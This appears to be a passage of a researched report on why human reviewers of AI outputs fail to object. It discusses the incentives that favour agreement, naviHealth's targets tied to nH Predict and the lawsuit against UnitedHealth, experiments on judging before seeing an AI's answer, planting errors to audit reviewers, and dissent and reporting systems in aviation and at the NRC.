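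A guaranteed long-term wage would remove the reason to bluff, but it might attract mainly unskilled applicants. Hiding the algorithm's answer from the manager would too, but the people who maintain the algorithm would still need to see its output, and the firm would find it harder to tell which workers were skilled.

### What decides which pressure wins

Either pressure changes the original model's threshold of 60 percent. The threshold falls to 40 percent if objecting makes a reviewer look perceptive and this is worth 3 points, and rises to 80 percent if objecting makes them look difficult and this loses them 3 points.

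Whether disagreeing with the AI counts for or against a reviewer depends largely on what the evaluator wants to find out. An evaluator deciding whether the reviewer is still needed will look for judgment that the AI lacks, and agreement is no evidence of that. If the aim is to find out whether staff have accepted a new tool, the evaluator will see disagreement as resistance. Evaluators who bought the tool or promised savings from it are more likely to be checking for acceptance.

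The cost of objecting also depends on what the evaluator can see. An evaluator who learns the results can reward accurate objections and discount the rest, but one who sees only how often reviewers object has to decide whether a high rate is good or bad. Reviewers will then object more or less often depending on which they think the evaluator prefers. This may be why Allegheny's staff worried about their number of overrides.

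An organization could reward objections, but if it doesn't know its reviewers' costs exactly, it could easily set the bonus too high. In the original model, a bonus of 8.25 points per objection would lower the reviewer's threshold to the 5 percent the organization wants, but slightly more than 9 points would make it worthwhile to object to everything.

A reviewer may also be judged by two people who want different things. A recruiter might override the software's ranking of candidates to impress a hiring manager who values a good eye for people, while the head of recruiting tracks how often staff use the software. If the head of recruiting sets the recruiter's pay, the recruiter will probably override fewer rankings to impress the hiring manager.

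Whether a target for using AI discourages objections depends on what it counts. If it counts the outputs an employee requests, they can reject every one and still meet it. But rejected outputs don't count toward a target based on how many end up in the finished work, so an employee who is close to missing it may accept an output they would otherwise have rewritten.

### Scores that reward agreement

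Paid raters can face a similar problem if their contractor measures quality by agreement. Suppose two raters judge each answer separately, and each earns a point if their marks match. One rater checks a drug dose and concludes there is a 70 percent chance it is wrong. This rater expects the other to glance at the answer and pass it, which happens 80 percent of the time with answers that look this good, so objecting would give only a 20 percent chance of earning the point.

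On average, the careful rater earns 0.8 points for passing the answer and 0.2 for failing it. The rater's own estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong doesn't affect this calculation. Even a rater who was certain that the dose was wrong would earn more by passing the answer, as long as the other rater was likely to miss the problem.

If the contractor instead compared the rater's mark with a pharmacist's, failing the answer would earn 0.7 points and passing it 0.3. The rater would then have a reason both to check the answer and to report what they found. Pharmacists cost more than a second rater, so a contractor might use them for only a small sample of answers. If raters could not tell which answers were in the sample, they would still have to treat every answer as if a pharmacist might see it.

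Agreement is a reasonable measure when most raters are careful and make unrelated mistakes, because a rater who often disagrees with careful colleagues is probably getting things wrong. It fails when raters share a bias, such as trusting any answer that sounds confident. Most of them then agree because they make the same mistake, and scoring raters on agreement discourages the one person who noticed it.

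### A target tied to an algorithm's prediction

naviHealth, a company that manages care for health insurers, measured agreement against its own algorithm. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. Much of naviHealth's work is for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient who has left the hospital will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with six million earlier patients in its database. Case managers, who include nurses and therapists, follow the patient's progress, and a company physician makes any final decision to stop paying.

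Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for case managers. In 2022, their patients' time in nursing homes had to stay within 3 percent of the algorithm's prediction. In 2023, the limit fell to less than 1 percent. The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients predicted to stay a total of 100 days could stay a total of about 101.

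A target like this limits how much a case manager can disagree across all their patients. If one of those ten patients needs three extra days, the case manager will miss the target unless others leave early. Asking for more time for one patient therefore makes it harder to ask on behalf of another, however strong the case for each.

The target would be hard to meet even if the algorithm were right on average. Suppose individual stays typically differ from the prediction by about five days in either direction, for unrelated reasons. The total for ten patients would then typically differ from the predicted total by about 16 days. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would exceed 101 days nearly half the time. With more patients, the variations would partly cancel out, but chance could still make a month's performance look poor.

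Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could get them disciplined or fired, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Missing the target might not have been enough on its own to get her fired.

Some staff doubted the predictions. One case manager was immediately skeptical when the algorithm allotted 17 days to a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The case manager was responsible for 27 patients and had recently had 40 in one week, too many to process everything correctly. Someone in that position might let a prediction stand because of the target, or because they had no time to build a case against it.

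Other employees objected, to little effect. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained internally that the company was cutting off seriously ill patients whom they had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told staff that one physician who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." Former employees also said that managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend care needed retraining.

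One kind of mistake was also more visible than the other. An unnecessary day in a nursing home counted against the target, but staff said they did not always find out what happened to patients who had left. In the original model, even a reviewer who is certain may gain nothing by objecting in this situation.

Appeals were an exception, since they drew attention to decisions that might be wrong. Managers monitored appeals too, and Lynch said a supervisor told her that she had too many. Although this might have encouraged case managers to request more time for patients before an appeal became necessary, Lynch took it to mean that she should have explained the decision to patients better. Successful appeals also lengthened stays, which the target discouraged.

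A training document told case managers how to answer nurses who argued that a patient was not safe to leave. The answer included explaining that the prediction came from a comparison with similar patients and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth told the reporters that the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay, which is reasonable because a nurse may well know something the algorithm does not. But the question also makes whoever disagrees with the algorithm prove their case, without requiring anyone to defend the prediction.

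The company said the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. It said supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed the target, and would not apply it to an individual patient. Ross and Herman's strongest evidence is that the target existed, since they saw it in documents and the company did not deny it. Their evidence of how often case managers gave in to it is much weaker, because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

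### What the lawsuit has decided so far

Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage. No court has decided whether this is true.

UnitedHealth denies this. According to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators (the filing's name for case managers) may approve care but may not deny it. If they cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review the case. The company also offered documents to show that it did not pay medical directors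 based on how many requests they approved or denied.

This differs from what the former case managers described. Lynch and others told Ross and Herman that most of their requests for extensions failed, and it is unclear why that would happen if coordinators could approve further care themselves. They may have had the authority on paper but expected trouble if they used it. Or the cases they remembered may have been ones they had referred to a physician because the need for care was doubtful.

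An older case also casts some doubt on the company's account. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a broken shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. Records that Ross and Herman obtained show that a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate two days before the denial. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The case involves a single denial from before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and it doesn't show that the medical director relied on the estimate or that anyone who handled the case privately disagreed with it.

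UnitedHealth argued in its filing that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators do not deny care. But a target could affect denials even if every physician were independent. Suppose a coordinator thinks a patient needs another week but is about to exceed the 1 percent limit. If the coordinator refers the case without arguing for the extra week, the physician will see no objection in the file and may sincerely conclude that the patient is ready to leave.

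The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, required the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined these coordinators and the medical directors. The documents must go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth's plans began using the tool, so that the plaintiffs can look for changes. The court also ordered the company to produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict. It refused to make the company disclose the tool's source code or the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

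The order leaves the question of how the company used the tool for later. An earlier ruling narrowed the lawsuit by dismissing several legal claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining dispute is whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts with members, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims. A company could keep that promise even if its staff were afraid to disagree with an algorithm.

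The court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced the contractor and the tool together, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed. It also doesn't show what the staff thought of the denials.

The lawsuit is still at an early stage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court for permission to represent other members as a class. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In August, the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

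The documents could provide better evidence about the consequences of objecting than the interviews do. The target became stricter between 2022 and 2023, so an analyst could compare how often case managers asked for more time for similar patients before and after the change. If they asked less often afterward, and nothing else at the company had changed, the stricter target would be the most likely reason. The analyst would also need the case managers' notes or messages from the time to find out whether they had stopped doubting the predictions or had only stopped saying so.

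## Do independent judgments and planted errors improve review?

If, before seeing the algorithm's prediction, naviHealth's case managers had written down how long they thought each patient needed care, the company's files would show whether they still doubted predictions they had stopped questioning aloud. Making their own estimates first might also have made them harder to sway.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

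Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgments. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI gave the right advice three quarters of the time. Its wrong answers overlooked the main source of carbohydrates on the plate, so participants could catch the mistake by looking carefully at the photograph.

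Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who used a forcing design. People with no AI found it 49 percent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy.

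Across all the meals, however, accuracy was almost the same with the immediate and forcing designs (56 and 57 percent). If forcing helped that much when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy by roughly five points when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

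Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do better against wrong advice when they liked and trusted the system less, so a good design could be unpopular with its users. Forcing helped everyone find the right ingredient, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking also became significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

### Does the order matter?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared answering before seeing an AI's suggestion with answering after seeing it. They asked 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians to each judge 12 images of skin conditions. In half of the design, people answered first, saw the AI's suggestion and then revised their answer. In the other half, they saw the suggestion with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden.

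The researchers called a participant deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants among the public by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though after adjustment for other factors this increase could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, when a language model explained the suggestion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

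That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, and the measure of deference is crude. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5 percent of the time, and most saw only two or three wrong suggestions. A physician with that accuracy who ignored the AI would have about a 78 percent chance of getting two such cases wrong, and could then be counted as deferential. Some of the physicians counted as following the AI therefore didn't know the answer, although random assignment still makes the comparison between the two orders fair.

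Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit from judging first when their heart-sound AI began to fail. Judging first did not raise overall accuracy in any of the three experiments, so the results conflict less than they seem to. They still differ in how people handled wrong advice. Buçinca's participants could check the photograph for the missing ingredient, whereas replaying an ambiguous heart sound may not help a physician. The AI's advertised accuracy had also given Schlicker's participants a reason to doubt themselves. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

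Reviewers who judge first can compare their answer with the AI's, but they may struggle to tell which is right. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients for diseases of the larynx, or voice box, before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 55.2 to 70.0 percent when the model was right and fell from 38.6 to 29.9 percent when it was wrong. When they disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 39 percent of the time if it was right and 30 percent if it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy still rose by about seven percentage points, because the model was right for 71 percent of the patients.

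A reviewer may judge the evidence correctly and still not act on that judgment. In a simulation described in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents classified breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the residents still classified the image correctly, they changed their recommendation to fit the estimate in 19.4 percent of cases. An organization that wants an independent judgment should therefore ask reviewers for their decision, as well as their reading of the evidence, before showing them the AI's answer.

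### What judging first costs

Judging first can be a disadvantage when the AI is very good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians judge cases either before or after seeing the opinion of an AI that scored about 87 percent alone. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent overall, and those who judged first scored 82 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points.

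Having clinicians judge first added little time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when they judged first and 631 seconds when the AI did, and the difference could be due to chance. But these were written cases that took more than ten minutes either way. A developer who had to write down a verdict before each of several dozen permission prompts would notice the extra work much more.

The AI in the trial was also supposed to analyze each case independently, but clinicians who judged first gave it their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of the judge-first cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A clinician who took this agreement as confirmation would have been mistaking a repetition of their own answer for a second opinion. To prevent this, the AI should produce its answer without seeing the reviewer's.

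Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's result can improve the records even if it does not improve decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. From these records, an organization can count how often reviewers abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's result and how often they corrected a wrong one, but it still has to ask them why they switched.

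### Keeping the two judgments apart

Someone other than the reviewer can settle the reviewer's disagreements with the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't.

Suppose the AI is right about 80 percent of cases, each person is right about 70 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 cases, the first person and the AI are both right on 560, both wrong on 60, and they disagree on 380. The second person settles 70 percent of the disagreements correctly, or 266. That makes 826 correct decisions, slightly more than the AI's 800. If each person were right only 60 percent of the time, the total would be 744, and the organization would do better to use the AI alone.

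Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The procedure was more accurate on all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. People who received advice they disagreed with tended to keep their own answer, adopting the AI's in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right. Independent tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of such cases.

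When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received advice. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. It is therefore a good way to raise average accuracy but a poor choice where a few AI errors would do most of the harm. It also cannot catch the 60 cases in the example that the first person and the AI both get wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that, with clinicians and language models too, a second reader adds safety only if the two fail on different cases.

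The procedure might suit an office where people are afraid to object, because the first reviewer never has to challenge the AI. If their answers differ, the case goes to somebody else. Berger and colleagues did not test this, though. They calculated their results by recombining judgments that people had already made, so nobody worked under the procedure. In a real office, a tiebreaker might guess which answer came from the AI and which from a junior colleague.

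The main drawback is that the procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. If a judgment takes ten minutes, 380 disagreements in 1,000 cases would add about 63 hours of work.

### Arguments for both answers

Another way to protect a reviewer's judgment is to present the case against the AI's answer as well as the case for it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 people who answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, then discussed them with a language model that was right on three of them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

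Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People who read both were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others and 75 percent for the model alone. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis, but they were worse at judging how likely their answers were to be right. Cognitive forcing also reduced the influence of bad advice but had a drawback.

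Participants found the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and gave arguments for it. In 40 others, participants found the answer by drawing out contradictions or questioning the model in several ways.

In a larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read the AI's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-generated questions to guide their research. The guided group scored 73 percent and the other group scored 74 percent.

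Doing the research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Many treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. This would be reasonable if their searches were likely to turn up a mistake, but the participants were not experts, and the guidance was poor. Subject experts judged that only 39 percent of the suggested questions about the AI's wrong answers would have led a nonexpert toward the right answer. So a rater who spends 20 minutes checking a drug dose may finish with less doubt and still be wrong.

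Both experiments used models from 2023 and people without specialist knowledge. A lawyer would know better where to look for a mistake in a legal answer. The results also provide little evidence about more elaborate methods, such as multi-round debates between AI systems.

### Accountability for being right

These designs give reviewers a better chance of forming their own view, and accountability gives them a reason to use it. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students had other instruments to check and made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy.

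*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. This suggests that accountability made them less dependent on the aid.

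Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Alternatively, the pilots may already have felt so responsible that the researchers could add little.

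The effect of accountability depends on what the reviewer has to answer for. If a company expects one output every 72 seconds, a reviewer who spends ten minutes checking one falls about seven outputs behind. Holding that person accountable for speed discourages careful checking. Accountability for agreement discourages objections, as naviHealth's target may have done. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people sometimes decide less well when they anticipate what a third party would prefer. An assessor who wants accurate reviews should therefore not reveal whether they hope the AI is right.

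An organization can hold reviewers accountable for accuracy only if it knows which outputs were wrong. It never finds this out for many outputs, which is the main reason to plant errors.

### How to plant an error

Airport security has used planted errors for more than 20 years. In a method called threat image projection, software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to an X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who press a button to report the threat then learn that it was fictional, and those who miss it also get a message. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could not otherwise tell how well its screeners would spot one.

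An organization that reviews AI outputs could do the same in four steps:

1. Experts confirm that a set of outputs is correct, then put one realistic mistake into each of 40 of them.
2. The organization mixes these 40 with ordinary outputs, at random and in the usual format.
3. Reviewers handle everything as they normally would, while the software stops any planted error they approve from taking effect.
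4. The organization counts how many planted errors they objected to, and how many outputs they objected to that experts had confirmed as correct.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for science. The first step is to establish the answer independently and keep a verified copy, so that nobody argues later about whether the planted error was really an error. The paper also recommends comparing people who receive neutral instructions with people who know they are conducting an audit. If the second group catches many more errors, the first group probably had the skill to find them but was not looking.

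Suppose reviewers object to 12 of 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 30 percent. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 18 to 45 percent (the 95 percent interval). If they caught 120 of 400, the range would narrow to about 26 to 35 percent.

The catch rate also helps to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose the same reviewers correctly objected to 15 real errors. If real errors were as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 50 in total, and about 35 got through. But a true catch rate of 45 percent would mean about 33 real errors, and 18 percent would mean about 83.

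These estimates depend heavily on how obvious the planted errors are. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts objected to 29 percent of the ratings that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four. A manager who planted only large errors would overestimate how well reviewers catch errors in general.

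Objections to correct outputs matter as well. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors overall and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers with the same rates would catch 22 errors and wrongly object to 95 correct outputs. That many wrong objections may be acceptable if an objection only leads to a second look, but not if it reverses the output.

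Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. If a system is 99 percent accurate, a careful reviewer has about a 60 percent chance of finding nothing wrong in 50 outputs. Planting an error in one output in 20 would cut that chance to about 5 percent. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted also have an excuse to object, since they can say they thought the output was a test.

### Unnoticed, or noticed and passed

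Reviewers may have missed the 28 planted errors they approved, or they may have noticed them and kept quiet. The organization can find out by asking reviewers about those approvals, because it knows where it planted the errors.

An outside researcher could interview each reviewer privately on the same day, using the 28 planted errors that reviewers had approved, mixed with correct outputs that the same people had approved. For each output, the researcher would ask whether the reviewer had thought at the time that it might well be wrong. The correct outputs are included because the question itself can make people suspect an output. If reviewers claim to have doubted 10 percent of the correct outputs and 10 of the 28 planted errors, some of those 10 claims are probably hindsight. Assuming that people who noticed nothing say yes 10 percent of the time, about eight of the doubts were real.

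| What happened to the planted error | Number | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer objected | 12 | Nothing further |
| The reviewer doubted it but approved it | 8 | Finding out why, then making objection safer, easier or more useful |
| The reviewer approved it without doubting it | 20 | More time, better evidence or training |

In this example, reviewers noticed half of the errors and reported 60 percent of those they noticed. The researcher should also ask reviewers how likely they thought an error was and why they approved the output. A reviewer who thought there was a 30 percent chance of error and had no way to request a second check may have made a sensible decision.

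The 20 errors that raised no doubt may not all have the same cause either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded what 36 people did and where they looked as they completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no error message. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a defect. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it. People who misread the evidence need help interpreting test results, and extra time might not be enough.

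In the teaching-video experiment, the experts failed to object to 56 percent of the planted errors but changed only 21 percent of their own ratings after seeing the errors. Some experts probably kept a rating that differed from the AI's and still did not object to the AI's. Researchers could ask them privately whether they thought the AI was wrong or found both ratings acceptable.

### How the tests can go wrong

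Reviewers may learn to recognize planted errors. If every one is a drug dose with an extra zero, they will start looking for extra zeros and may pay less attention to everything else. They will catch more of the planted errors, while real errors get through as before. Anthropic's test avoided this by showing each tester only one dangerous command, but an organization that tests the same people every month has to keep changing the errors, preferably by copying mistakes its AI has made.

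Reviewing 40 planted errors at ten minutes each also takes almost seven hours, in addition to the experts' time. Planted errors need careful handling because an altered prescription, unlike a fictional bomb on a screen, could do harm if the software failed to stop it from reaching a patient. If developers use approvals as training data, they must remove the planted errors first.

Using the results to punish people is a more serious danger. Reviewers who lose pay for every planted error they miss could protect themselves by objecting to anything slightly unusual, or by warning one another when they spot a test. An organization can detect excessive objections by counting those made to correct outputs, but the warnings are harder to detect.

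Punishment would also make the private interviews less reliable. Admitting to having approved an output despite doubting it looks worse than admitting to an oversight. If managers could see the answers, the reviewers who approved the eight errors they doubted would have a strong reason to say they had noticed nothing. The organization would then count 28 unnoticed errors and might spend money training those reviewers to notice problems they had already noticed.

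## Does cheap and visible dissent improve review?

The reviewers who doubted eight planted errors and approved them anyway needed an easier way to mention a problem, and perhaps some sign that colleagues had doubts too.

### Cheap objections and visible ones

Replacing a form with a button makes objecting easier, and telling the rest of the office about objections makes them visible. An organization can do either without the other. A confidential hotline makes it easy to object, but colleagues don't hear about the objections. Everyone can see a signed dissent attached to a decision, but the person who signed it may suffer for it later.

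Hiding every objection also does harm. Reviewers may think they are alone in their doubts, as the men in Riyadh underestimated their neighbors' support for women's work. Warnings may also not reach the people who need them. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks before, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

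An organization can get some of both benefits by publishing counts without names, such as "14 of our 60 reviewers logged a doubt about this tool last month." In Kuran's terms, the notice could push some reviewers past their thresholds for voicing doubt without exposing anybody. It should give the number of reviewers who logged doubts, because one unhappy reviewer could log a hundred.

Counts of objections protect reviewers less well in a small office. If one of ten reviewers has objected, the other nine can probably guess who it was. A manager could withhold any number below five, but this would hide the first few objections when other reviewers most need to know about them. Combining counts from several months or teams is a better compromise, though reviewers would learn of objections later.

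### Designs for a single verdict

A doubt button lets a reviewer approve an output and mark it as doubtful with one click. The work goes ahead while someone else takes a second look. A reviewer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of error can report that doubt without rejecting the output. This works only for outputs that people can correct afterwards. If a developer doubts a command that deletes files, clicking the button has to pause the command, which delays the developer's work.

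Requiring the same justification for both verdicts, as Colorado's draft rules would for contested decisions, would also make objecting less work relative to approving. But a one-minute reason for each of 970 approvals would take more than 16 hours. The software could instead ask for a reason after a random tenth of all verdicts, both approvals and objections. Reviewers would then save no effort by approving. In the earlier model of reviewers' incentives, that alone lowers the level of doubt at which objecting is worthwhile from 60 to 33 percent. Some reviewers would still paste in the same sentence every time.

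When several people review the same output, they can submit their verdicts simultaneously, so nobody can wait to see what the others do. But their names are still on the verdicts, so this does little for a reviewer who is afraid of the manager. A secret ballot removes that fear, but then nobody can ask the objector what was wrong.

In a meeting, the most junior person can speak first, before hearing what the boss thinks. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes a 1950s experiment with Navy bomber crews that shows why rank matters. When the pilot knew the correct answer to a problem, 94 percent of the group accepted it, compared with 80 percent when the navigator knew it and 63 percent when the gunner did. The experiment compared ranks rather than speaking orders, so it doesn't show that going first would have helped the gunner. Speaking first might stop the gunner from deferring,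 but it can't make the pilot listen. It may also frighten a junior reviewer who knows that the boss chose the tool. Writing verdicts down before anyone speaks would reduce the temptation to guess what the boss wants to hear.

A second reviewer can also check an output without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Suppose the first reviewer catches 20 of 50 errors, and the second, without seeing the verdict, catches 40 percent of the other 30. That adds 12. If seeing "approved" makes the second reviewer half as likely to object, the second review adds only six. Once there is a second reviewer, catching the other six requires only hiding the verdict, but reviewing everything twice doubles the hours.

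None of this will last if objections go unanswered. Allegheny's staff gave up explaining their overrides partly because they often heard nothing back. Each objection should get a written reply, which can be short but should address the reviewer's point. When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refuse to agree to a draft, a manager must summarize the objection in the manager's own words, and the objector must confirm that the summary is right, according to Lutz and Cole (2025) in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*. At the US Food and Drug Administration, a decision-maker who rejects a recommendation made in a dispute must write a memo explaining why, according to Harrison (2018) in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an NRC staff evaluation.

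### Limited immunity for pilots

Reviewers also need protection when they make honest mistakes, and aviation has offered it for 50 years. After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for a national system for reporting hazards and near misses, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognized people would not trust a program run by the agency that punishes them.

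Pilots who report their own violation can avoid a fine or a suspended license, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists limits on this immunity. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the pilot was unqualified. The pilot must send the report within ten days and must not have been found in violation during the previous five years. Even then, the FAA may record a violation.

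Reports to NASA are confidential rather than anonymous. Two analysts screen each one within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details. NASA removes the name and destroys the original only after that. This addresses a common objection to anonymous reporting, that nobody can ask the reporter a follow-up question. An organization could handle reviewers' doubts about AI outputs the same way if someone outside the reviewer's chain of command kept the name until the check was finished.

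The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in most months, up from about 400 a month in its early days, and the total has passed 2.3 million. NASA has sent out over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, for example, an alert about two charts that gave different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, led an FAA office to arrange a correction. But NASA can't order anyone to fix anything, and it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable." The figures show that people will report in large numbers when it is safe to do so, but not how much safer flying became as a result.

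The volume of reports has also been a problem. In an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director said that funding had been flat since 1997. Analysts looked at every report but fully processed only 20 percent. Full processing included contacting the person who filed the report and adding it to the public database.

Much of what pilots report has already gone wrong, often through their own mistake. The closest parallel in AI review is a reviewer who approves an output and later realizes the approval was wrong. An organization that promised not to punish anyone who reported such a mistake within ten days would hear about errors it would otherwise miss. The promise would do less to encourage a reviewer who doubts an output while approving it to speak up, because that reviewer has broken no rule and needs no immunity.

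### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

NRC staff can formally object to a draft by refusing to concur, or to a position the agency has already adopted by filing a "differing professional opinion". The NRC introduced the differing-opinion procedure around 1976, apparently because some employees had taken technical concerns to the public. Staff use these two procedures about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), although the agency makes thousands of decisions.

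The agency's surveys conflict on what happens to people who object. The NRC (2014) wrote to the 12 people who had filed differing opinions since 2004 and still worked there. Nine replied, and all of them said management had heard their views. Seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covers a survey of staff who had refused to concur with a draft. Of those who took part, 75 percent said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work, and only 32 percent said their views had been fully considered.

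Neither result is representative. The NRC didn't ask filers who had left the agency, and they may have been the unhappiest. Government Executive doesn't say how many people answered the other survey. An internal study of reprisals, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), adds some independent evidence. The agency's inspector general confirmed that several employees' ratings had dropped in the period right after they refused to concur, but could not establish that the refusals caused the drops.

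Some employees who have not objected also fear the consequences of doing so. In a 2015 staff survey quoted in the study, about 62 percent of employees were willing to use the formal procedures and about 15 percent were not. Of the unwilling, 82 percent, or about one in eight of all employees, said they feared negative consequences.

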